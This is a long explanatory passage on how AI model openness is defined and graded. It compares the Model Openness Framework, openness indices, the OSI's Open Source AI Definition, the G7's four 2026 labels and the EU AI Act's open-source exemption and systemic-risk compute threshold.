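|---|---|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture | | Final weights | Technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling, adds | Training, inference and evaluation code, supporting libraries | Evaluation data | | |
| I, Open Science, adds | Data preprocessing code | Training datasets | Weights saved during training | Research paper |

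A data card summarises a dataset without reproducing it. White and colleagues treat weights as a form of data and recommend data licences for them because the usual open-source licences were written for software.

People can use, change and share a Class III model, but they can't confirm everything its developer says about it. Class II also lets them test those claims and find faults. Class I comes close to letting outsiders repeat the whole project.

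To reach a class, a developer must publish every required component under an open licence, except that the training data for Class I may have any licence or none. Heron gets no class because the company published neither a technical report nor a data card. BLOOM fails because its licence restricts some uses. White and colleagues thus treat a licence as either open or not, and grade only completeness, meaning how many components are available. They prefer classes to a calculated index because developers can see from a class what to publish next.

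Developers rate themselves through a web form that awards a badge, and others can dispute the result. Every class requires published weights, so a group that published all its data, code and documentation but kept the weights private would have no class, just like a group that published nothing.

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) scores releases on 14 dimensions. Five cover the availability of the source code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights from later tuning. Six cover documentation, including peer-reviewed papers. The last three are a packaged version, an API and the licence. Each dimension earns 1 point if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, and the total determines a model's rank.

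They illustrate the method with BloomZ, a chat model based on BLOOM, and Meta's Llama 2, both of which their developers called open source. The BloomZ team published the code for training the model and described its data in detail. Meta shared only scripts for running Llama 2, and described the training data as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta tuned Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons of answers, which it did not release. The weights of both models were available, although Meta required users to request access.

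The survey covers 40 text generators and six image generators. About a third of the text generators were released with their weights and little else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low.

The ranking grew into the European Open Source AI Index, a website that also covers code, video and audio models. Its December 2025 version still has 14 criteria, but some have changed. For example, one now concerns the hardware behind a model, and the licence criterion covers every data source and all the training code. With over 50 models from more than 25 providers, the table had become too large for many readers, so the makers added guides and filters. Visitors can now ignore the overall ranking and list every model that comes with both source code and scientific documentation.

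Other frameworks avoid a single ranking. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) rates code from C1 to C5 and, separately, data from D1 to D5. The rating depends mainly on the licence, which earns up to five points for permissions such as commercial use and modification. If a developer withholds code or data that others need to reproduce the model accurately, that component counts as fully closed, even if the rest of it is public.

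"Unpacking Open Source AI", published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, presents a framework that also goes component by component. The paper came out of the meeting recorded in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. According to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, it separates data, code, weights, documentation and other parts, and considers how the openness of each affects who can inspect a system, use it or build on it.

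*Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) places a release on three axes. Materials are what the developer publishes, permissions are what others may do with it, and production context is how people organise the model's development and upkeep. Code, data, weights and documentation cover only the first axis. The paper also sets three baselines (publicly available weights, open weights and open-source AI) and matches kinds of release to purposes. Open weights spread the technology, small bundles of documentation help auditors, and public funding can pay for complete releases for science.

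### Three models under the four labels

The table applies the labels to OLMo Instruct, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and to two better-known models.

| | OLMo Instruct | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-open | Yes | Partly: code to run the model but not to train it | Partly: scripts to run the model but not to train it |
| Data-open | Yes | No | No |
| Weight-open | Yes | Yes, under a permissive licence | Yes, on request and under a restrictive licence |
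| Documentation-open | Yes | Partly: training methods but not the data | Partly: a paper and a model card with little on the data |

The entries for OLMo and Llama 2 follow Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who place OLMo among the few models close to full openness. The R1 entries combine the survey by Nobel and colleagues with Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. The survey by Nobel and colleagues also suggests that the newer Llama 4 would get almost the same entries as Llama 2.

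R1 and Llama 2 look almost alike in the table, but the Model Openness Framework classifies them differently. Smith and colleagues report that R1 was in Class III in January 2025, whereas Llama 2's licence excludes it from every class. The labels show what a developer has published, so they need a note on use openness, which is the freedom to use that material as one likes. For a start-up choosing between the two models, that note might matter more than anything else in the table.

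### What a total score hides

Suppose Heron's company publishes the base weights and the tuned weights, offers an unrestricted API and uses an approved open licence. Heron earns 4 of 14 points under Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's scoring. A second company keeps the weights of its model, Egret, private, but publishes all the data from both rounds of training, a datasheet describing that data and a full description of the model's architecture. Egret also earns 4 points.

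Anyone with suitable hardware could remove Heron's refusals, but only Egret's developer could run Egret. The novelist could find out whether Egret's developer used her books, but not whether Heron's did. The equal totals don't show these differences, which matter most to her and to anyone worried about misuse.

This is a general problem with totals. With three possible ratings on each of 14 dimensions, there are 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 different profiles but only 29 possible totals, from 0 to 14 in steps of a half. A total of 7 could come from any of 616,227 profiles.

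Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that their equal weighting is only one option, and suggest counting training data more heavily where it matters most. Egret would then rank above Heron, which would help the novelist. But the score still would not help somebody decide whether a release is safe, because public weights raise it under any of these weightings, even though they may be a reason for concern.

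Judging models by one component can mislead even more. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that almost half of the text generators in their survey would count as open if public weights were enough, but only a handful would if the test were openness about instruction-tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### The case for deciding component by component

Nobel and colleagues want governments to make policy for each component separately, an approach they call differential openness. They argue that publishing source code delivers nearly all the benefits of openness in software, so lawmakers could concentrate on that one component. An AI system has many components, often controlled by different companies. Besides data, code and weights, they list computing power, system prompts (standing instructions that shape a model's answers), safety controls and records, applications,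 and the people who do the work.

They then argue that openness is a means to other ends, and they consider safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. Opening a component may help one of these and harm another, or both help and harm the same one. If a bank publishes the tests for its fraud detector, customers can check that the detector works, but criminals can learn how to get past it. Since the balance of help and harm differs between components, a single rule for "open AI" will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

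Nobel and colleagues apply this to liability law. A developer that releases dangerous weights "as is" can argue in court that it no longer controls what people do with them. A developer that publishes its safety tests and logs gives anyone who sues it evidence to use against it. The law therefore discourages some of the most useful transparency but does little to discourage the release of weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse. They suggest weakening the legal defences of developers who recklessly distribute high-risk components, and protecting those who publish what auditors need. They admit that broader liability could crush small projects that can't afford a lawsuit.

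Government purchasing offers a gentler method. An agency could require open documentation and standard interfaces from its suppliers even if their models stay private.

Nobel and colleagues also worry that an all-or-nothing view of openness makes bans more likely. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers duties that continued after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody could fulfil these duties for weights that people had already downloaded. If legislators can regulate components separately, they have options between banning a release and ignoring it.

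The main difficulty is that the components depend on one another. Public weights are of little use to a start-up that can't rent enough chips, and an open application reveals little if it relies on a closed model. Nobel and colleagues accept that some effects can't be predicted, and recommend rules that governments can revise. But revising a rule can't reverse the release of weights, so their advice works better for documentation and purchasing than for the most dangerous decisions.

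They criticise a 2024 US government report for concentrating almost entirely on weights. The criticism is fair if the aim is competition or accountability, for which data and computing power matter a great deal, but weaker if the aim is to prevent misuse, since weights are the component that lets people use a finished model outside its developer's control. What counts as open also reasonably depends on the purpose of the definition. Tse and colleagues, whose framework deals with the risks of frontier models, count the release of weights alone as an open release, while Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who care about scientific scrutiny, refuse to call such a release open source.

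The approach also provides no rule for weighing safety against innovation. It shows legislators which trade-offs they face, but people who weigh these goals differently will still disagree about whether to release a particular model.

### Publishing everything except the weights

If weights carry most of the risk of misuse, a developer with a dangerous model could keep control of it by withholding the weights, and still publish the data and documentation. Outsiders could then search the data for illegal images, personal details and pirated books. They could also see which languages and groups of people it neglects, and check whether it contains questions from public tests, which would inflate the model's scores.

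But data and recipes can spread capability too. The cost of training a very large model is a strong barrier, but it does not stop a government or a big company, and a tested recipe and a clean dataset could save them years of work. Small datasets may be a greater worry. Someone with a few thousand well-chosen examples doesn't need the developer's weights if another company's open model is good enough to fine-tune. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2025 project on mathematical reasoning that relied on the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen and on published reasoning traces from Gemini, whose weights Google keeps private. Someone could combine fine-tuning data for designing viruses with open weights in the same way.

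Transparency about safety measures can also help people restore a dangerous ability. If a company removed hacking material from a model's training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and then published the deleted files to show how careful it had been, people could use them to teach the model what it had missed. A developer that withholds weights because of a dangerous ability therefore has to check whether the data and training recipe would help others reproduce it. The developer could publish a data card and let approved researchers inspect the riskiest files under supervision.

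Withholding the weights also makes the developer's claims hard to check. The developer might claim in Heron's documentation that the model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons. Without access to Heron, outsiders could read the test questions and the evaluation code but could not run the tests. An API would let them repeat the tests, but they would have to trust that the hosted model was the one described in the documentation, and they could not inspect its internals. Even with all the training data, they could not easily prove that Heron was trained on it, because they would have to repeat the training.

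Independent auditors could examine the weights on the company's own machines. The UK's AI Safety Institute set some precedent for outside testing when it evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release. The public would have to rely on the auditors' competence and independence, which is better than relying on the developer alone but falls far short of letting anyone check.

Publishing everything except the weights lets outsiders scrutinise a model's dataset but does little to help them scrutinise its behaviour. It is worth doing when the weights are too dangerous to release, provided that the developer screens the data and gives an independent party access to the model.

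Many developers publish weights without data. The French company Mistral gave competition as its reason for not sharing details of its training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suspect that companies also fear lawsuits, and dismiss most talk of safety as a cover for these concerns. Their survey can't establish companies' motives because it only records what they disclosed. Still, fear of competition and lawsuits would explain the pattern better than fear of misuse, which would give companies more reason to withhold the weights than a description of the data.

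### Open-washing and the case for a stricter label

Open-washing means claiming more openness than a release offers. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe a common version they call release by blog post. A company announces an "open source" model with a table of impressive test results but no peer-reviewed paper and hardly any information about the data. When Meta did this with Llama 3, *Wired* and *Fortune* repeated "open source" in their headlines. The European Open Source AI Index traces the practice to Google's BERT in 2018, and in August 2025 it described Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, as the least open "open" AI assistant.

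Some of the mislabelling is probably accidental. White and colleagues note that many developers do not realise open-source licences were designed for ordinary software. Deliberate or not, mislabelling can draw attention and money away from projects that publish everything, and researchers may choose a model for its openness and then find that they can't study how it was made.

Graded labels could make this worse, because companies may stop at the lowest grade that sounds good. Llama fails a yes-or-no standard that requires training code and information about the data, so Meta cannot advertise it as meeting that standard. With grades, almost every release has a label with "open" in it. The lowest class of the Model Openness Framework comes with a badge and the name "Open Model", though it requires neither the training data nor the training code.

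Although Liesenfeld and Dingemanse favour grading, they compare the danger to fair trade coffee, where a movement to support farmers set standards that became weaker after large companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé joined. They predict that AI companies will lobby to make the easiest dimensions count most. Smith and colleagues likewise regard the authority to define openness as a form of power that a few large technology companies already exercise more than most.

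The usual argument for grading openness is that almost no competitive model meets a strict definition. The analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models and set aside 28 as closed. Of the other 40, half had licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, but none met its Open Source AI Definition. A yes-or-no label would put all 40 in the same category as models that nobody can download. It would not help a hospital choose between R1 and Llama, and DeepSeek would get no credit for publishing its training methods.

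A strict label is therefore a poor tool for comparing today's leading models, but it still has uses. The standard is demanding but not impossible, since OLMo comes close to full openness, though it is not among the most powerful models. Even if few models earn the label, scientists can use it to find models they can study from beginning to end, and public funders can ask for it.

The objection is strongest against overall grades and badges, which let a strong component make up for a missing one or hide its absence. It is weaker against the four labels if developers have to use all of them, because "weight-open, data-closed" is much harder to advertise than "open". *Beyond the Binary* accepts that developers may have good reasons to withhold components, but calls for more precision about which ones they share. Developers should also say which ones they withhold, because advertising a model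 only as "weight-open" can still mislead people.

Separate labels would also make false claims easier to punish. Nobel and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat open-washing as a deceptive trade practice if they have clear definitions to judge it by. An official may struggle to prove that a model is not "open", but can easily check whether a company that calls its model data-open has published the data.

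## The G7's four labels for open AI

People can agree about which parts of a model are public and still disagree about whether its developer may call it "open source". Much of the disagreement concerns training data. Some programmers would use the term only for models whose training data anyone can download. Others reply that the law often forbids developers from publishing that data. In May 2026 the G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, proposed four labels for different kinds of release.

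### The Open Source AI Definition

The dispute peaked in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires developers to give everyone four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

Studying or modifying ordinary software requires its source code, the form in which a programmer would choose to edit the program. For a trained model, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, and what it calls "data information."

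Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must also list any data that other people can download or buy, and say where to get them.

The text of the definition does not require developers to release the data themselves, but according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, they must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on. Suppose Heron's company paid contractors to write 50,000 sample answers and owns all the rights to them. The definition's text would let the company describe the answers and keep the files private, but the OSI's explanation would require it to publish them.

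Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI does not treat these results as certifications and does not review individual models.

### Whether open source should require the data

Supporters of requiring the data compare models to software. A contributor to *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, likened a model's weights to a compiled program, and its data and training code to the source. Programmers could immediately rebuild the database program PostgreSQL from its source code if every compiled copy disappeared, but nobody could rebuild Llama's weights without Meta's data and code. The security writer Bruce Schneier also argues that a neural network's training data are its source code, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert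 the Definition of “Open Source AI”*.

Outsiders also need the data to audit a model. The developer writes the data information, and a reader who has only that description can't tell whether it is complete. A company might describe its data as public web pages and overlook a pirated library among them. Kühn (2024) objects in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the definition does not let the public reproduce the scientific process of building these systems. Kühn, who writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a software users' rights group, blames the OSI for deciding in advance that some existing systems had to qualify, which gave influence to companies that would profit from the label. Kühn wanted the OSI to publish recommendations instead of a definition, and expects a good answer on training data to take at least a decade.

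The argument against requiring the data is mostly legal. The main example in the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a post from the drafting period, is the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Its hosts took it down after a copyright complaint, although sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan. If open source required sharing the data, Pythia might count as open source only in Japan, or lose the label long after people had built products on it. All Things Open points out that European law can have a similar effect, because its exceptions for text and data mining let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them.

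Privacy and licensing can also keep developers from publishing training data. A hospital can't publish its patients' records. In federated learning, a model trains on data that stay on many separate machines, so nobody assembles a dataset to publish. A developer that has paid Reddit for its users' posts probably can't give them away. The OSI also suspects that secretive companies train on the same questionable material as open projects, but are much harder to sue because outsiders can't see it. It thinks a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

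The OSI rejects the comparison of training data with source code as well. Researchers who want to change a finished model don't necessarily go back to the training data, and even a model's makers struggle to repeat a training run reliably. During drafting, volunteers judged the training code more important than the data for modifying a system.

This is a good answer for people who want to modify a model, but a weak one for people who want to study it. Someone who wants to improve Heron's Amharic can start from the weights, but the novelist checking whether her books were used in training still needs the data. The legal obstacles may excuse a developer for withholding the data, but the model is still harder to audit without it.

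The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, separates the question of whether a model is free from whether using it is excusable. Kooyman's slides for the foundation list "training data should be free" among the points it considers settled. Yet FOSS Force (2025) quotes the foundation as accepting that there may be valid moral reasons to withhold medical records used as training data. The foundation would still call a model trained on them nonfree, but using it could be ethically excusable if it did vital work such as diagnosing disease, its software was free and users could retrain it.

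The volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, did not settle the matter either. A proposal recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have excluded models from the main archive if they came without their original training data or programs. Eight people seconded it, but the proposer withdrew it.

### The G7 Vision

The G7's digital and technology ministers approved their labels in Paris on 29 May 2026. The OSI had spent three months helping to draft and negotiate the text, according to the Open Source Initiative (2026). The result, in which the G7 (2026) set out a "Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language", rests on four principles:

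1. Openness is community-driven. Developers, researchers and other users have shaped its norms, and governments should keep working with them.
2. Openness is a spectrum. People should state how open a model is instead of calling it "open" without qualification.
3. AI has multiple elements. The G7 names use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data, and allows for others.
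4. Labels should be appropriate. Anyone who describes an AI as open should at least state which components are available, and whether restrictions apply.

The four labels combine the five named elements as follows. Every label requires the developer to release the listed parts free of charge.

| Label | Weights and deployment code | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Open source | Required | Required in full |
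| Open Source AI | Required | Open source | Required | Required, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer must then describe the missing data |
| Open Weights AI | Required | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or type of business | Not required | Not required |

The third label, "Open Weights", is narrower than the usual sense of "open-weight", which covers both of the lower tiers. RedMonk's *Open and Closed*, published on 15 May 2026, two weeks before the Vision, used "open weight" for models with restrictive licences and "fully open" for those with open-source licences. A model that RedMonk called "open weight" is therefore "Weights Available" in the G7's terms, and one that it called "fully open" might be only "Open Weights".

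### Two exceptions for unshareable data

The OSI and the G7 both allow for models whose data the developer can't publish, but the G7 is stricter about releasing data and more lenient about documenting them. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition requires a description of all the data, whether or not they are public. The G7's Open Source AI label requires the data themselves unless sharing is impossible, and requires a description only of what is missing.

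Heron, for example, has no legal or technical barrier to publishing its 50,000 sample answers. If it kept them private, it could still meet the text of the OSI's definition, but the best G7 label it could get would be Open Weights AI. A hospital that withheld patients' scans but described them properly could meet both standards.

The G7's wording does not make it entirely clear whether Open Source AI requires publishing the full training data. It describes Open Source AI as including "possibly full training data", and RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* takes this to mean that a developer may publish the data or not. The OSI, which helped write the text, reads it as allowing exceptions only when publication is legally or technically impossible. The OSI's reading is more convincing, because an exception for impossible cases would serve no purpose if publishing the data were optional.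 The glossary's list of what a description of the data contains also begins "This must should include", a smaller slip that leaves it uncertain whether the list is mandatory.

The ministers do not define "legally impossible" or say who decides when it applies. Many developers risk being sued for sharing their data, which is different from being clearly prohibited from sharing it. But a cautious lawyer could call almost any web dataset legally impossible to share. A company could also create the obstacle itself by buying data under a contract that forbids sharing. The exception works best when a developer says which law or contract prevents publication and which part of the data it covers, so that others can challenge the claim.

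### How to label a release

Four questions are enough to sort a release:

1. Can anyone download the weights free of charge, together with the code needed to run them? If not, the release has no label.
2. Do they come with an open-source licence that does not restrict use? If not, the release is Weights Available AI.
3. Has the developer published the complete training code under such a licence? If not, it is Open Weights AI.
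4. Has the developer published all the training data on the same terms? If so, it is Open Source AI with Open Data. If some are missing because sharing them is legally or technically impossible, and the developer has described them, it is Open Source AI. If the developer could share them but has not, it is Open Weights AI.

The second question can be hard to answer. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) warns that some models on the site carry the open-source Apache licence although their makers trained them using Llama, whose terms do not allow this. Checking a fine-tuned model therefore means checking the original model's licence too. New licences can also be hard to classify. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, asked the OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI models. Nvidia already uses it for 19 models,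 but RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) describes approval as uncertain. The G7 defines an open-source licence by what it permits and refers readers to published lists of such licences, so people could disagree about a licence that seems to qualify but is not on a list.

Kimi K3 passes the first question but fails the second because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot, so it is Weights Available AI. TechNode reported that Moonshot put the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in November. K3.1 Pro had no label before then, and the release qualified it for at least the lowest one. Because a model's label can change, it is only reliable if it comes with a date.

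The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in late 2025. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the models have an Apache 2.0 licence and that their main dataset, Dolma 3, contains six trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the training code, intermediate versions of the weights and training logs are also public. Ai2 (2025) describes this as its principle for every release that year. Olmo 3 passes all four questions, so it is Open Source AI with Open Data.

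One legal doubt about that result is that Ai2 can license its collection but does not own the copyright in the millions of other people's web pages in it. The OSI raised the same concern about the first version of Dolma, though it noted that nobody had sued. If a court ordered Ai2 to withdraw Dolma 3, Olmo 3 would drop to Open Source AI, provided that Ai2 described the missing data. Having two upper tiers reduces the problem the OSI saw in the Pile, because a model that loses its dataset can still be called "open source".

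Two models with the same name can have different labels. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under an Apache licence, but the licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial use, so only the smaller version passes the second question.

The order of the questions also means that quite different models can get the same label. BLOOM is Weights Available AI because of its restrictive licence, and so is Llama 2, although BLOOM's data and training code are public and Llama 2's are not. In the terms of the Dual Openness Framework, process openness cannot raise a model's label until its use openness is complete. The lowest tier also covers very different licences. It includes both Moonshot's K3 and its earlier K2, although K3's terms are much stricter.

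### RedMonk's count

Within days of the labels' publication, RedMonk applied them to the 68 models in its survey. Of the 40 that were open in some sense, 20 were Weights Available AI, 20 were Open Weights AI, and none reached the two upper tiers.

Some companies came closer than others, though not close enough to change their labels. DeepSeek had published code for part of its training, along with scripts for distillation (training one model on another's output), but not the whole pipeline. IBM had documented its methods in detail without releasing the code, and Meta had shared scripts for fine-tuning Llama.

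RedMonk's count of zero models in the upper tiers depends on how it chose its sample. It left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data, code and weights, because it did not consider them competitive. The count therefore shows only that no model RedMonk considers competitive meets the G7's standard for open source. Even this finding depends on the debatable choice to exclude OLMo. RedMonk's survey in May included IBM's Granite models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, and Interconnects, whose author helped build Olmo 3, called that model's 32-billion-parameter version the best base model of its size. RedMonk could reasonably say that Olmo 3 is no rival to K3, which has almost 90 times as many parameters, but the same is true of the Granite models it included.

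The sample is also tiny compared with the whole field. RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in May and found that almost 70% had no licence. Read literally, the G7's labels fit none of these models, since each label requires either an open-source licence or a restrictive one. More than two thirds of the licensed models had an OSI-approved licence, compared with half in RedMonk's sample of 40. By September RedMonk was tracking 96 models, 51% of them open in some way, but it did not divide the new total into tiers.

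RedMonk concludes from its count that the G7 has in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights", since a definition hardly matters if no major competitive model can meet it. RedMonk welcomes this because companies could then advertise their openness without weakening the meaning of "open source". The count supports RedMonk's prediction about marketing, but the upper labels are still useful to scientists and public funders.

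### What the labels do not cover

The labels are voluntary. The ministers call their text a non-binding reference and leave existing law unchanged, so a G7 label does not decide whether a model counts as open source under the European Union's AI Act. The OSI can't enforce the term "open source" either. Kühn notes that it never secured a trademark on the term, so it could not stop Meta from calling Llama open source. RedMonk doubts that the G7 can compel companies to adopt the labels, and asks whether governments or industry should define such terms at all.

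Developers' habit of using the terms loosely is another obstacle. In October 2026 Ai2 announced that it was "open-sourcing" AstaBrief, a model that writes scientific reports, and in the next sentence called it an "open-weights model". If one of the most open developers uses the two terms interchangeably, companies with more to gain from confusion are unlikely to be more careful. Governments could still give the labels some force by writing them into grants and purchasing contracts.

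A developer can earn any of the four labels without publishing a model card, a technical report or test results, whereas even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework requires all three. The one exception is that a developer that withholds data must describe what is missing. A developer that publishes all its data, even trillions of tokens, could therefore reach the top tier without describing what the data contains. The ministers stress the importance of transparency about documentation, but it doesn't affect the label. A fifth question, about what the developer has documented, would help readers, especially those who can't test the model themselves.

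The largest omission is risk. The ministers mention security vulnerabilities and dual-use concerns, meaning that people could put the same technology to harmful use. But they rank releases only from most to least open, and do not say how open a model should be if it could help someone attack a power grid. The OSI deliberately left safety out of its own definition, to be discussed separately. Leaving it out is fair in a definition, which describes a release rather than judging it, but becomes a problem if a government treats the most open label as a target for every model.

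For misuse, whether a model's weights are public matters more than which of the four labels it has. All four require public weights, so people can fine-tune away the refusals of any model that qualifies. The ministers still call for more work on the risks of AI "that is not fully open", and give malicious use as an example. Their focus makes sense for accountability, which is harder when data are missing, but full openness does not prevent misuse and can make it easier. To reach either upper tier, for example, Moonshot would have to publish the code it used to filter K3.1 Pro's training data, which could show others how it identified the hacking material it removed.

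The ranking gives developers a small reason to drop licence terms meant to prevent harm. OpenRAIL licences, the most common family on Hugging Face without OSI approval, allow broad use but forbid a list of harmful purposes. A developer that chooses one gets the lowest label, just as Moonshot does for protecting its income. Removing the ban on harmful uses, with no other change, would move the model up a tier. The ban won't stop an anonymous user with a downloaded copy, but it can give the developer grounds to act against a company that openly sells a harmful service.

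## The EU AI Act's exemption for open models and its limit at systemic risk

In the European Union, a model's openness affects its developer's legal duties, whereas the G7's labels have no legal force. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act waives some of the paperwork for models with a free and open-source licence, unless they are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Providers of models that pose systemic risk also have safety duties. The Act does not ban publishing the weights of any of these models.

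### Which duties an open model escapes

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lists four documentation duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products (downstream providers), have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

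| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

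The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and the economy, and a developer that publishes the weights and explains how to use them is already being transparent. The copyright policy and the summary of training data are still required because an open release may reveal little about that data. The novelist who wants to know whether Heron was trained on her books is therefore entitled only to a summary of the training data.

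The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines make exceptions for narrow models, so a speech recogniser such as Whisper would fall outside the rules however much computing power its training used. When a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the developer, not Hugging Face, is the provider. DeepSeek and Moonshot have the same duties as a European company if they offer their models in the EU.

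The EU amended the Act in 2026 in response to problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to the open-source exemption or the threshold for systemic risk.

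### What counts as free and open source

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on similar terms. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it limits use to research, forbids redistribution, requires a further licence above a certain number of users, or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

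Llama 3 does not qualify for the exemption because of its limit of 700 million monthly users, and Kimi K3 does not because large hosting businesses need an agreement with Moonshot. The earlier Kimi K2 probably qualifies, even though it falls in the lowest tier of the G7's labels. Its extra term only requires very successful products to display the model's name, which resembles the credit that the Commission allows.

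The Commission is also more lenient than the G7 about bans on harmful use. A licence can keep the exemption if it restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A developer could therefore ban the use of its model to design weapons without losing the exemption. But the guidelines also state that the licence should not restrict use beyond credit and sharing terms, which is hard to reconcile with this allowance. A narrow ban would be safer for a developer than the long list of forbidden purposes in BLOOM's licence.

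To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, information on its architecture and information on its use. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into other systems. The developer can withhold the training code and data, so a release can qualify while falling well short of the Open Source AI Definition.

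A developer that charges for its model loses the exemption, and the Commission defines charging broadly. It includes offering a model free to academics but charging companies, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with a fee or paid advertisements. Collecting personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the data are used only for the model's security. Meta's access form for Llama 3 would have to meet that test even if the rest of the licence were acceptable. Optional paid services are allowed, so a developer can sell access to its own hosted copy of a model that anyone may download for free.

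A developer also cannot claim the exemption before it publishes the weights. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing them. A developer that does this in the EU needs the full documentation on the first day of sales, whatever licence it later chooses.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under the Act, a systemic risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread widely and do significant harm, for example to public health or security. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

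A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, notification can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out the extra duties while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid classification by citing the model's safeguards, a rule that particularly suits open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

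DeepSeek-V3 shows how the estimate works. It has 671 billion parameters (weights), but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of them, about 37 billion, to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

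V3's training compute is about a third of the threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. V3 also came out before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet any remaining duties.

Whether V3 exceeds the threshold depends on whether the formula uses total or active parameters. The European Commission's guidelines give the same formula with total parameters, but only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. V3 is not dense, and applying this version to it would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The guidelines' more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, supports using active parameters.

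Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b. With the values in the Commission's worked example, 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, also below the threshold.

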